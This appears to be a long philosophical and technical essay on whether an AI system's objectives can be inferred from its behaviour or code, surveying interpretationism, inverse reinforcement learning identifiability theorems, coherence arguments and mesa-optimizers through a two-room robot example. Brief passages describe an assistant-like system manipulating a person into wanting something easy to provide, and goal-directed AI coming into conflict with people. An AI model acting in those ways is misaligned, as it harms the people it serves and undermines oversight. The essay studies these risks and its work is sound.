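Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are structures in the brain, written in an inner "language of thought", and that they cause what people do. He rejected the idea that they are only patterns that an interpreter can find in behaviour. In his view, a cleaner process lies behind the rough patterns that an interpreter sees, just as a simple rule lay behind Dennett's noisy images. Fred Dretske also looked to inner states, and held that what a state represents depends on the information it carries. For these representationalists, a network has a goal only if it contains a state with the right content and the right causal role. If so, a full description of the mechanism would be much more likely to favour one attribution of a goal over others.

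Representationalists object that Dennett's view cannot distinguish a system that acts on a goal from one that only behaves as if it did. Two systems could respond identically even if only one contained a representation of the goal, and a large enough look-up table could imitate an agent. This objection is hard for Dennett to answer because he holds that a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it reliably predicts its behavior.

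Dennett has a better reply to the related complaint that a mere pattern cannot cause anything. A sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by would understand it. Their beliefs predict the size of the crowd better than the colour of the lettering does, and he holds that finding such a predictive pattern is finding a causal power.

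Dennett's main objection to Fodor is that a neat pattern need not have a neat cause. He made a second set of images by scattering black dots in five loose clusters, then repeatedly choosing a narrow strip at random and turning all of it black or white, whichever colour was more common there. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appeared, although the starting image had none. Beliefs and desires may seem equally definite only because people describe a messy underlying process in separate words. If so, someone who searched the brain for inner sentences would find none, even though people could predict behaviour very well by talking about beliefs and desires.

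Finding an inner state would also not settle what it represents, as the thermostat's dial shows. Explaining what a state represents by the information it carries works best for perception, where the state can vary with the thing that causes it. A goal often concerns something that has not happened and may never happen, so there may be nothing yet for the state to vary with.

### What ChatGPT wants

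Philosophers have recently applied both approaches to language models. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes *interpretationism* as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view does not require a particular inner state to correspond to each belief.

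Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply a version of this to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. They call their position objective interpretationism and compare psychology with geology. Tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology, and they belong in that theory only if they help explain the geological data. In psychology the data are behaviour, so ChatGPT has desires if the best theory of its behaviour includes them, whether or not the network contains structured inner representations. Goldstein and Lederman deny that these would be desires only in an "as if" sense, since nobody thinks tectonic plates are only "as if" objects.

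Goldstein and Lederman also treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. A model may play a patient tutor in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in another, and it may be a mistake to look for one set of desires behind both. All these agents share the same weights, so if Goldstein and Lederman are right, the weights alone do not determine what any one agent wants. A description that fixes an agent's objective would also have to include the conversation so far.

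The comparison with geology supports the claim that desires are real better than the claim that a person has only one correct set of them. Geologists agree on one theory of plates, whereas Jones and Brown might have equally good theories of Ella. An objective interpretationist would then need some way to choose between them, or would have to accept that nothing determines which desires Ella has.

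In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions that several theories set for having internal representations, but they find the evidence about stable dispositions to act inconclusive. The second finding matters more for goals, because a network could represent a great deal about the world without pursuing anything.

### From computation to attitudes

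David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's problem to neural networks. The task is to work out a network's *propositional attitudes* from known computational facts, such as its structure, weights, activations and history, and from relevant facts about its environment. Propositional attitudes are attitudes such as belief or desire towards a proposition, for example that it is hot outside.

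Chalmers argues that finding the concepts active in a network is not enough to identify its goals. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents that lenders often deny loans to a certain group might believe this happens or might have it as a goal.

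Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Producing a full log would take nearly complete knowledge of the computation, which researchers can have for an artificial network, and a complete theory of what gives a state its content, which nobody has. Chalmers thinks partial theories are likely to be possible and expects the project to take decades.

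The theories Chalmers surveys mostly hold that a state's content depends both on what the state carries information about and on how the system uses it. He acknowledges that accounts based on use often leave many indeterminacies. His example for desire is such an account, on which a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. All three corridor attributions that include a desire meet this condition.

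Some contents may also depend on the environment, as with the mouse that seeks cheese in one maze and lemons in another. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the environment to the data, or using descriptions that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a reply to Chalmers, argues for starting from behaviour. It proposes that an inner representation counts as a belief only if it is accurate where we would expect the system to be right, fits with the system's other representations, occurs across different subjects and guides what the system does. The accuracy requirement has no direct equivalent for goals, because goals are not true or false.

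This difference creates a practical problem for *probes*, small models that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Chalmers describes a network that plays the board game Othello. Researchers could train probes to predict which squares held black tiles because they already knew where the tiles were. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need examples of networks whose goals they already knew.

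## Proofs that behaviour never singles out one objective

A researcher who needs examples of systems with known goals might try to infer the goals from behaviour. Several mathematical results limit what an observer can learn this way, even one who knows a system's entire policy. The simplest assume the system understands its surroundings and always chooses well. Others drop one of these assumptions, and many more objectives then fit the behaviour.

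The same example can illustrate all the proofs. A robot lives in a flat with two rooms, a kitchen and a study. At each step it either stays or switches rooms. Its policy is to switch when in the kitchen and stay when in the study, so it goes to the study and never leaves. A reward function scores each of the four combinations of room and action. The robot's total is the sum of its scores over all future steps, with each step counting half as much as the one before. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher total from either room.

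The natural guess is that the robot is rewarded for being in the study, with one point for each step it begins there and nothing for steps it begins in the kitchen. Under this reward function, staying in the study forever earns 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which comes to 2, while leaving for one step and coming back earns 1.5. From the kitchen, switching at once earns 1, and waiting a step first earns 0.5. The robot's policy is therefore optimal for this reward function, as it is for the others in the table.

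| Reward function | Kitchen, stay | Kitchen, switch | Study, stay | Study, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in the study | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 3 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| Shaped | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Follow the policy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Five rewards for one robot

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of recovering a reward function from behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell encountered this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) when they set out to describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls solutions like the zero reward "just silly", but the definition of optimality does not exclude them.

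The rescaled reward multiplies the first row by 10 and adds 3, a harmless change like the one to the corridor scores.

The shaped reward is also harmless, although it looks much less so. Each room has a number called its potential, here 0 for the kitchen and 4 for the study. The score for each step is adjusted by adding half the potential of the room where the robot ends up, because the next step is discounted by half, and subtracting the potential of the room where it began. Over a whole route, these adjustments cancel except for the potential of the starting room. Every total from the study therefore falls by 4, every total from the kitchen stays the same, and the policies keep their ranking. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other kind of addition preserves them in every environment.

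With the shaped reward, the robot loses a point for every step it stays in the study, but staying is still best because it would lose three points by leaving. Someone who saw only that row of the table might conclude that the robot dislikes the study and is stuck there.

However, the two rewards would produce different behaviour in a robot that looked only one step ahead. Such a robot would have no reason to leave the kitchen under the original reward, because both actions score 0 there, but it would leave at once under the shaped reward. So whether two reward functions amount to the same objective depends partly on how the system plans.

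The reward in the last row is one point for whatever the policy does and nothing for anything else. Following the policy earns 2 from either room, and a single departure loses a point. The same construction works for any deterministic policy, one that always responds the same way to the same situation. For example, if the robot switched rooms at every step, a point for each switch would make that policy the only optimal one. Attributing such a reward is degenerate, like saying that the corridor agent wants to move right at every step.

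Because many reward functions fit the same policy, Ng and Russell looked for the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, which has no margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and depend only on the room, the widest margin comes from giving the study 1 and the kitchen −1. A wrong move in either room then loses one point. But a reward that gives 1 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it has a margin of two points. So when rewards can depend on actions, choosing the widest margin can favour a degenerate answer over a sensible one.

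Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They get further by studying agents whose choices are partly random. Researchers commonly assume that such agents choose better actions more often, according to an exact exponential formula. If a robot in the kitchen chooses to switch rather than stay 62% of the time, the formula implies that switching is worth about 0.5 more than staying. The frequencies then show how much the robot prefers one action to another, but only because the observer has assumed a particular link between value and choice.

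### A goal for every deterministic policy

So far the observer has known how the flat works and has assumed that the robot knows it too. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let the robot's beliefs vary along with its goal. They combine the two in a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that receives the system's actions, sends back sensor readings and produces a success signal that the system cannot see. The goal is to maximise the chance of at least one success. A system is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other system could do better in it, and an observer may then treat the system as believing in that environment and pursuing that goal.

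They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. "Uniquely" means that the goal and beliefs together determine the policy, which does not rule out other goals and beliefs that lead to the same policy.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that every deterministic policy has such a teleo-environment by building one. For the robot, the imagined flat shows it the kitchen or the study at random, whatever it does. As long as the robot has done exactly what its policy prescribes, each step has a ¾ chance of success. After its first departure, it enters an environment called "doom", where success never occurs. A robot that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs at the third step has had three chances, so it fails with probability ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64. Any other departure also leaves some chance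 of failure, because any sequence of readings can occur.

The chance of success at each step must be less than 1. If the robot could be sure that it had already succeeded, all its later actions would be equally good, and its policy would no longer be the only optimal one.

The other half of the theorem concerns policies that involve chance. Suppose the robot tosses a coin the first time it is in the kitchen to decide whether to switch or stay. Its probability of success is the average of the probabilities for two robots, one that would switch and one that would stay. At least one of these does as well as the robot with the coin, so the robot with the coin cannot be uniquely optimal. Likewise, a language model that picks its words at random from the probabilities it computes may be optimal for many goals, but some other policy will always do equally well.

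This half can fail if the comparison covers only systems with limited abilities. For example, a driver might have to take the second of two identical exits without being able to remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off leads to the wrong exit, and never turning off misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, the best any driver without a memory can do.

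McGregor and colleagues describe their result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". Even a deterministic system with no apparent purpose behaves ideally for some goal and set of beliefs, so an observer cannot identify agents by testing for a distinctive feature in their behaviour.

Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as new information arrives would not help single out one objective. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any exchange with the environment, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, except that the system must reason as if it had not yet succeeded. It can ignore the possibility that it has succeeded, because its actions would then no longer matter.

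McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework identifies only which attributions are consistent, not which are better or more natural. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying that the agent believes any departure from that behaviour would be fatal to its goal. They suspect that an account of limited cognitive resources may provide a way to rank attributions. The theorem therefore removes one possible test for goals, but it gives no reason to take the doom attribution as seriously as the desire to be in the study.

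### When competence is also unknown

People often fail to get what they want, and a network may too. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered what an observer can infer about an agent's goals without assuming that the agent is good at pursuing them. They were mainly interested in human preferences, but their basic results apply to any agent with a deterministic policy.

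Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent's competence as a *planner*, a map from reward functions to policies. A perfectly rational planner maps each reward function to an optimal policy for it, while other planners might be short-sighted or make systematic mistakes. An attribution pairs a planner with a reward function, and it is compatible with the agent if the planner maps that reward function to the agent's actual policy. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so the observer would learn nothing by watching the agent for longer.

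Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. A planner that ignores its reward function and always produces that policy is enough to prove this. Also, any planner that can produce the policy does so for at least one reward function. So knowing the policy rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could never have produced it.

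The next table shows five compatible pairs for the robot. A "minimiser" acts as a good planner would if every score had the opposite sign. A "greedy" planner considers only the next score.

| Planner | Kitchen, stay | Kitchen, switch | Study, stay | Study, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted maximiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Far-sighted minimiser | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
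| Greedy maximiser | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy minimiser | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. In one, the robot wants nothing and just has this policy. In another, it wants to do exactly what it does. In the third, it wants to avoid exactly what it does and fails at every step.

The second row reverses both signs of the sensible attribution in the first, and it describes a fault that could occur. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to seek the kitchen but accidentally crosses the wires for its two actions, staying and switching rooms. The robot then leaves the kitchen when it tries to stay there, and stays in the study when it tries to leave, so it behaves exactly like a properly working robot that seeks the study.

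Suppose a helper has to act on the robot's behalf. With scores limited to between −1 and 1, totals range from −2 to 2, so the worst possible choice loses 4 compared with the best. For any fixed rule the helper follows, some reward function gives −1 for everything the rule does and 1 for the opposite, so the helper loses the full 4. Choosing at random can reduce the worst-case loss, but Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that no policy can bring it below half of the maximum, here 2.

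When an agent is known to be rational, an observer can often tell many rival rewards apart by watching it act in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this need not work when the agent's rationality is unknown. Even in a new flat, the robot with crossed wires would still act like a robot with the opposite goal. They regard their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that we cannot derive what ought to be only from what is.

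### Why simplicity does not decide

Results like Theorem 1 are common in learning theory, and the usual answer to them is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses among the many that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this principle is not enough to infer goals from behaviour.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the simplest pair compatible with some policy takes 1,000 bits. A program can recover the policy from this pair by applying the planner to the reward, which might take 20 more bits. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair, with a planner that ignores rewards and a reward of zero, might take 30 more. The degenerate pair therefore takes at most 1,050 bits. The same argument works for the other two degenerate pairs, so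 all three are always close to the simplest pair in complexity.

Reversing both signs is another short operation, so a pair and its reversal differ at most slightly in length. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes someone who wants a thing from someone who wants to avoid it but always chooses wrongly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would call reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a human has to specify the size of every bias. It would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so an account that adopts one set of judgements contains information that is not in the policy. Finally,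 nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

This conjecture matters because Occam's razor could still select the reasonable pair if that pair were the shortest, even by a little. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times more likely. The evidence that the reasonable pair is not the shortest comes from human psychology and may not carry over to machines. For example, the shortest description of a chess program that searches for winning moves may be its search routine and its goal.

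The result also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short conversions between pairs, but they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The choice of language matters most for pairs with reversed signs. One of them will be slightly shorter in a language that has "maximise" as a basic command, and the other will be shorter in a language built around "minimise", which engineers often prefer.

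A conference reviewer of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) objected that being "among the simplest" pairs means little if the constants in the argument are large, because an enormous number of pairs may qualify. The reviewer thought the first theorem added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, but called the result about simplicity the paper's main new contribution.

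Armstrong and Mindermann also consider several changes to the measure. Counting a program's running time does not help, because a planner that ignores rewards takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, because the greedy planner and the zero reward are both extremely simple. Requiring the two to be equally complex still allows a mix of degenerate pairs, such as one in which the robot ignores rewards in the kitchen and is greedy in the study. Later proposals set stricter requirements for how the description must work.

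### The dispute over coherence

The reward for following one's own policy also comes up in a dispute about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. A *coherence argument* tries to show that a sensible agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. For example, someone who would pay to swap the kitchen for the hall, the hall for the study and the study for the kitchen could lose money by repeating these swaps. Some people have concluded that a highly intelligent system would avoid such losses and so would maximise a utility function, which would lead it to pursue goals in a way that could put it in conflict with people.

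The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that scores what the system actually does above everything else. Shah's example was a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its twitches and 0 to any others, but it is not trying to bring anything about. So the fact that a system maximises a utility function does not show that it has goals.

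Fernandez replied, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, that the objection is technically sound but doesn't address when it is a good idea to describe something as a maximiser. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and choose whatever action best produces the consequences that the twitches in fact have, but it would be longer and predict no better. A chess program, as in Dennett's example, is easier to predict by thinking about how to win. Fernandez proposes that behaviour is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat the system as a maximiser.

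This is a good reason to set aside the reward for following the policy, but the best way to predict something depends on who is predicting. Shah answered that many people without technical training understand a laptop best by imagining that it is pursuing a goal, but that this is no reason to conclude that laptops will try to take over the world. Shah also saw no real conflict between the two positions, since the original aim was to get people to base arguments about risk on goals rather than on utility functions. Fernandez's proposal also gives little help with reversed signs, because someone who thinks the robot is failing to avoid the study will predict its behaviour as well as someone who thinks it wants to be there.

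Another reply is that coherence, though compatible with any behaviour, still creates a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends this view, and the group's summary, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, considers what would follow if systems tended to become more coherent over time. Such a tendency would at most make a future system more likely to have some goal, and would not help anyone find out which goal a finished system has.

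### Objectives about rooms alone

A more direct response to Shah's point is to restrict what an objective can be about. The twitching robot's utility function refers to the robot's own actions, and so does the reward for following the policy. People usually understand goals to be about how the world turns out. Suppose, then, that a reward may depend only on the state of the world, here the room the robot is in.

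In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition that Ng and Russell found for this case. A policy is optimal exactly when each action it chooses leads to states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. The condition gives different answers for different policies when applied to the flat.

| Policy | Rewards on rooms that make it optimal |
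|---|---|
| Go to the study and stay there | Study at least as good as kitchen |
| Go to the kitchen and stay there | Kitchen at least as good as study |
| Switch at every step | Only equal scores for both rooms |
| Stay at every step | Only equal scores for both rooms |

Under this restriction, the only rewards that fit a robot that switches rooms at every step are those that make it indifferent, because otherwise it would have to prefer the study when it is in the kitchen and the kitchen when it is in the study. If a rational robot goes to the study and stays there, the only objectives that fit are indifference and a preference for the study.

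That result depends on having so few rooms. If we add a hall that connects directly to the kitchen and the study, and the robot goes straight to the study from anywhere, it may value the hall almost as much as the study or hardly more than the kitchen. Its policy doesn't show which. Larger environments leave far more of these comparisons undetermined, though locking the study would reveal some of them.

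The restriction also depends on what the observer counts as part of the state. If the state includes whether the robot has just moved, a reward for having moved depends only on the state, and switching at every step becomes optimal again. The observer could exclude such variables because they record the robot's behaviour rather than facts about the flat, but the mathematics contains no such distinction.

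The restriction also does not solve the problem of unknown competence. A desire to avoid the study is as much about rooms as a desire to be there, so the restriction does not rule out the robot with crossed wires.

### Choices between gambles

Another objection is that utility theory has more content than Shah's argument suggests. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's choices between gambles maximise expected utility if they satisfy four axioms, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The utility function is unique except for rescaling, which seems to be what an observer needs.

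Gambles can distinguish between objectives that are all consistent with the robot's policy. Suppose the study is worth 1 and the kitchen 0, and the robot must choose between the hall for certain and an even chance of the study or the kitchen. A robot that values the hall at 0.9 will take the hall, and one that values it at 0.1 will gamble.

The axioms also rule out some patterns of preference. Suppose the robot prefers the study to the hall, but prefers an even chance of the hall or the kitchen to an even chance of the study or the kitchen. No utility function on rooms can produce both preferences, because the kitchen adds the same amount to the expected utility of each gamble. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay from 2023, stresses that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an "if and only if", so an agent whose preferences violate any of the axioms cannot be maximising expected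 utility.

An observer can always avoid this verdict by describing the outcomes more finely. Ending up in the kitchen may be worse after missing the study than after missing the hall, since the robot has lost a better chance. If these count as different outcomes, the two choices no longer conflict. When every outcome is a complete history of the world, no observed series of choices can break the rules, and Shah's argument applies again. It applies most easily when the choices involve no chance, because the axioms about gambles then constrain nothing.

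The theorem also takes preferences as given. McGregor and colleagues do not, because an observer sees only choices, which depend on beliefs as well. A robot that values the hall at 0.9 would still gamble if it wrongly believed it had a 95% chance of reaching the study. If its wires were crossed, it might try to take the hall and get the gamble instead.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems apply to human observers as much as to machines, yet people judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. The two researchers infer that people must share some assumptions that were not learned from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions*: beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

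Two modest assumptions can narrow the five pairs to one. Assuming that the robot's policy earns more than acting at random would excludes both minimisers and the robot that wants nothing. Assuming also that the robot cares only about rooms excludes the reward for following the policy, which leaves only the desire to be in the study. Both assumptions are sensible for a robot in working order, but for one with crossed wires they give the opposite of its real goal. An observer cannot tell from the policy which kind of robot this is.

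Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a reason to look for the smallest sufficient set of assumptions. Simplicity alone is too weak, and the assumption that people are rational apart from random errors is too strong because human mistakes are systematic. They hope that assumptions of intermediate strength will let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

One of their appendices shows why the choice matters. Suppose someone follows one policy normally and another after a drug or propaganda has changed their behaviour. An observer could say that the person is rational throughout and has a goal that includes acting differently when manipulated, or that the goal stayed the same and the manipulation overrode it. Both accounts fit the whole policy. A machine designed to satisfy the person's goal that gave even a small probability to the first account might do best, by its own measure,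 by manipulating the person into wanting something easy to provide.

In the final appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider evidence from inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the steps of Alice's algorithm could reveal which goal she has, provided that its variables mean what their names imply.

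## What reading the code adds

Alice's poker hand suggests that looking inside an agent could answer questions that its behaviour leaves open. The proofs about behaviour cannot test this idea because they don't distinguish between agents with the same policy. A program short enough to read in full is a better test.

### An agent with one bit of memory

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent, H, that can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). An outside observer controls a third button, X. H begins by pressing B(0) once per turn and switches to its other button whenever the observer presses X. It shuts off after a fixed number of turns. This is the whole algorithm, and apart from a turn counter, it needs only one bit of memory to record which button to press.

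Armstrong offers three reward functions for H. R(0) gives a point for each press of B(0), and R(1) gives a point for each press of B(1). R(2) gives a point for pressing B(0) after an even number of presses of X, or B(1) after an odd number. If H runs for ten turns and the observer presses X after the fourth and seventh, H presses B(0) seven times and B(1) three times.

| Reward | What pressing X does to H | H's score | How an observer could help H |
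|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | Overrides it, like forced brain surgery | 7 | Never press X |
| R(1) | Frees it, as if from tiresome social duties | 3 | Press X once, at the start |
| R(2) | Changes which button it enjoys | 10 | Pressing X makes no difference |

Neither the bit nor the rule for flipping it singles out one row. R(2) is close to a degenerate attribution, since it rewards H for doing what its program does. But even if we exclude R(2), R(0) and R(1) remain, and they differ on every press.

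One commenter answered that H has no values and that the framework doesn't apply to it. A retractable pen also changes its behavior when someone presses a button, but nobody attributes values to it. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially unexamined ones, are like H because they shift with random considerations that may not be relevant.

The pen comparison seems right about H, but the commenter allowed that a reward function does apply to a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the action with the highest reward. Such a system could behave exactly as H does. On this view, two agents with the same policy can differ in whether they have an objective at all, and we can tell which one does by reading the code.

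Another reader told Armstrong that if nobody built an agent from a planner and a reward, no division of it into those parts is true, though some are useful. This would also apply to trained networks, since training adjusts weights without assembling labelled parts. However, hearts are real parts of animals, even though natural selection did not assemble animals from labelled parts either.

### Four wirings for one bias

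Armstrong's next example is about anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence what people will pay. A simplified person sees an object and a random number from 0 to 99, then offers a price. The price is three quarters of the object's value to them plus a quarter of the number. If the object is worth £20 to them, they offer £15 after seeing 0 and £35 after seeing 80.

The person's valuation is the average of three estimates, based on their need for the object, its emotional appeal and a comparison with similar objects. Armstrong draws four wirings that produce the same price but add the number at different points. For example, suppose the three estimates are 24, 12 and 24, which average 20. Three quarters of each is 18, 9 and 18. Adding 60 (three quarters of the number, 80) to any one of these brings their average to 35.

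In two of the wirings, the number feeds into the estimates of need and of similar objects. A random number is irrelevant to both, so its influence looks like an error. In another wiring, the number feeds into emotional appeal. Hearing a number could affect how someone feels, as a scream would, and perhaps this person enjoys naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. The anchor's influence then looks more like a preference. The remaining wiring supports neither interpretation over the other.

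The verdict relies largely on how the parts are labelled. Armstrong accepts that swapping the names "emotion" and "similarity" should not change it, so an observer has to justify each name by what the part does in other circumstances. For example, the similarity part should retrieve memories of similar objects whenever it runs. One objection is that an observer could then find the difference from behaviour alone, given varied enough inputs. Armstrong replies that this works for tidy diagrams but becomes much harder once a few stray connections link the parts.

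A later version of the example makes its assumption explicit. An agent watches a film and then offers either £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate. In one scenario, the film shows a wheel landing on £0.01 or £100, and the agent offers more after the higher number. In the other, the film shows whether the bar contains nuts, and the agent offers more if it does. Inside the agent, a "modeller" picks out the important facts and passes them to an "assessor", which has also seen the film and returns a price. The modeller mentions the nuts but not the wheel. Armstrong adds the assumption that anything the modeller leaves out is irrelevant to the agent's reward, which makes the effect of the wheel a bias and the liking for nuts a taste.

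A second agent offers the same prices, but its modeller refers to the wheel and not to the nuts. The same rule now gives the opposite verdict, which Armstrong accepts, adding only that such an agent would not be much like a human. The two agents have the same policy, so the verdicts differ only because their code differs.

### Whether the no-free-lunch result survives

Armstrong argues that the theorem about planners and rewards still holds for someone who can read the code. Many different algorithms can implement the same planner, so replacing planners with algorithms only gives the observer more candidates, and every reward function still fits.

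This version of the argument requires an algorithm only to produce the right policy, so it doesn't use what the observer learned from reading the code. A fairer test would also require the algorithm, once given its reward, to run exactly as the observed code does. The theorem still holds under this requirement, because an algorithm can accept any reward function, ignore it and run the observed code. Every reward function is therefore compatible with every step that H, or a chess program, runs.

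An observer can block this move by also requiring that some part of the code use the reward function to score options and that the rest of the code rely on those scores. No reward function then fits H, because H doesn't score anything. A chess program may have a scoring routine that meets the requirement. This requirement is a bridging rule, an assumption that connects facts about code to claims about objectives. Observers can't get the rule from the code itself, but once they adopt one, they can use the code to decide between attributions.

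Structure can therefore still be evidence of a network's objective, despite this result. The height of a column of mercury is good evidence of temperature, but only if we assume that mercury expands as it warms. We can check one thermometer against another, but we have no independent measure of a network's objective against which to check a bridging rule from structure to objective. Armstrong hoped that the assumptions could be fairly light, but was unsatisfied with having no principled reason for them except that they gave the right answer in one case.

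Weak assumptions about how code divides into parts leave many divisions possible. Suppose the only rule is that observations must feed into "beliefs" and "preferences", which must both feed into an "action selector". An observer could swap the first two labels without breaking the rule. They could also reduce beliefs and preferences to parts that only pass information along, and call the rest of the code the action selector. Choosing the simplest division would favour this last one, because specifying where its parts begin and end takes less information. Armstrong proposes requiring more of each concept, for example that observations should change preferences more slowly than beliefs. Each requirement excludes some divisions, but it also adds an assumption about what a preference is.

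### Agents that model themselves

Armstrong looked for a less arbitrary rule in agents that predict their own behaviour. Suppose the person in the pricing example plans ahead using a model of their future self that leaves out the random number. The model's forecast is wrong, but Armstrong suggests that the model could still describe the person's values correctly, in which case the anchor is only a bias.

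In a stronger version, the person can prevent their future self from seeing the number. They do so whenever, and only when, they are aware of its effect. They seem to be resisting the anchor, which is a good reason to call its effect a bias. Armstrong proposes defining an agent's reward as the one it models itself as having.

This definition takes its standard of rationality from the agent, not the observer. But the observer still has to decide which part of the code is a self-model and, when that model doesn't match the agent's behaviour, whether it is a bad forecast or a good statement of values. Self-models also change. A commenter imagined a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing their mind about whether they value it or are merely addicted. Armstrong replied that such cases are probably indeterminate in principle, though good judgements about them are possible in practice.

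### Programs that search for the best outcome

An objective is easiest to read from code when the program compares possible outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* this way, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

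Training is a search through possible weights. When it produces a network that also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and the criterion it uses its *mesa-objective*. They distinguish the mesa-objective, which depends entirely on the network's internal workings, from the *behavioural objective*, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the network's behaviour. Even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

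The corridor with two doors shows how much reading the code could add. Suppose the tiny network were replaced with a program that lists every route of up to ten moves, predicts where each one ends, looks up the score of that outcome and follows the route with the highest score, choosing the shortest if there is a tie. One copy gives 1 for leaving by the blue door and 0 for leaving by the red door or staying inside. Another copy also gives 1 for staying inside. Both copies move right from every square, but anyone who reads their score tables can see which one seeks the blue door and which only avoids the red one.

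Even with the code, observers could disagree about the second program's objective. It always leaves by the blue door because of its rule for ties, so someone could say that its first priority is to avoid the red door and its second is to get out quickly. Whether that rule is part of the objective or part of the search depends on where the observer divides the code.

Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal also applies to this program. The 1 beside the blue door could measure how much the program dislikes that outcome, and the search could find what it dislikes most. An engineer could also store −1 for the blue door and have the program pick the lowest score. The sign of a stored number therefore isn't enough to show whether the program seeks or avoids an outcome. If the bridging rule is that an objective is whatever the search selects for, both versions of the program seek the blue door, and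 this rules out the reversed reading.

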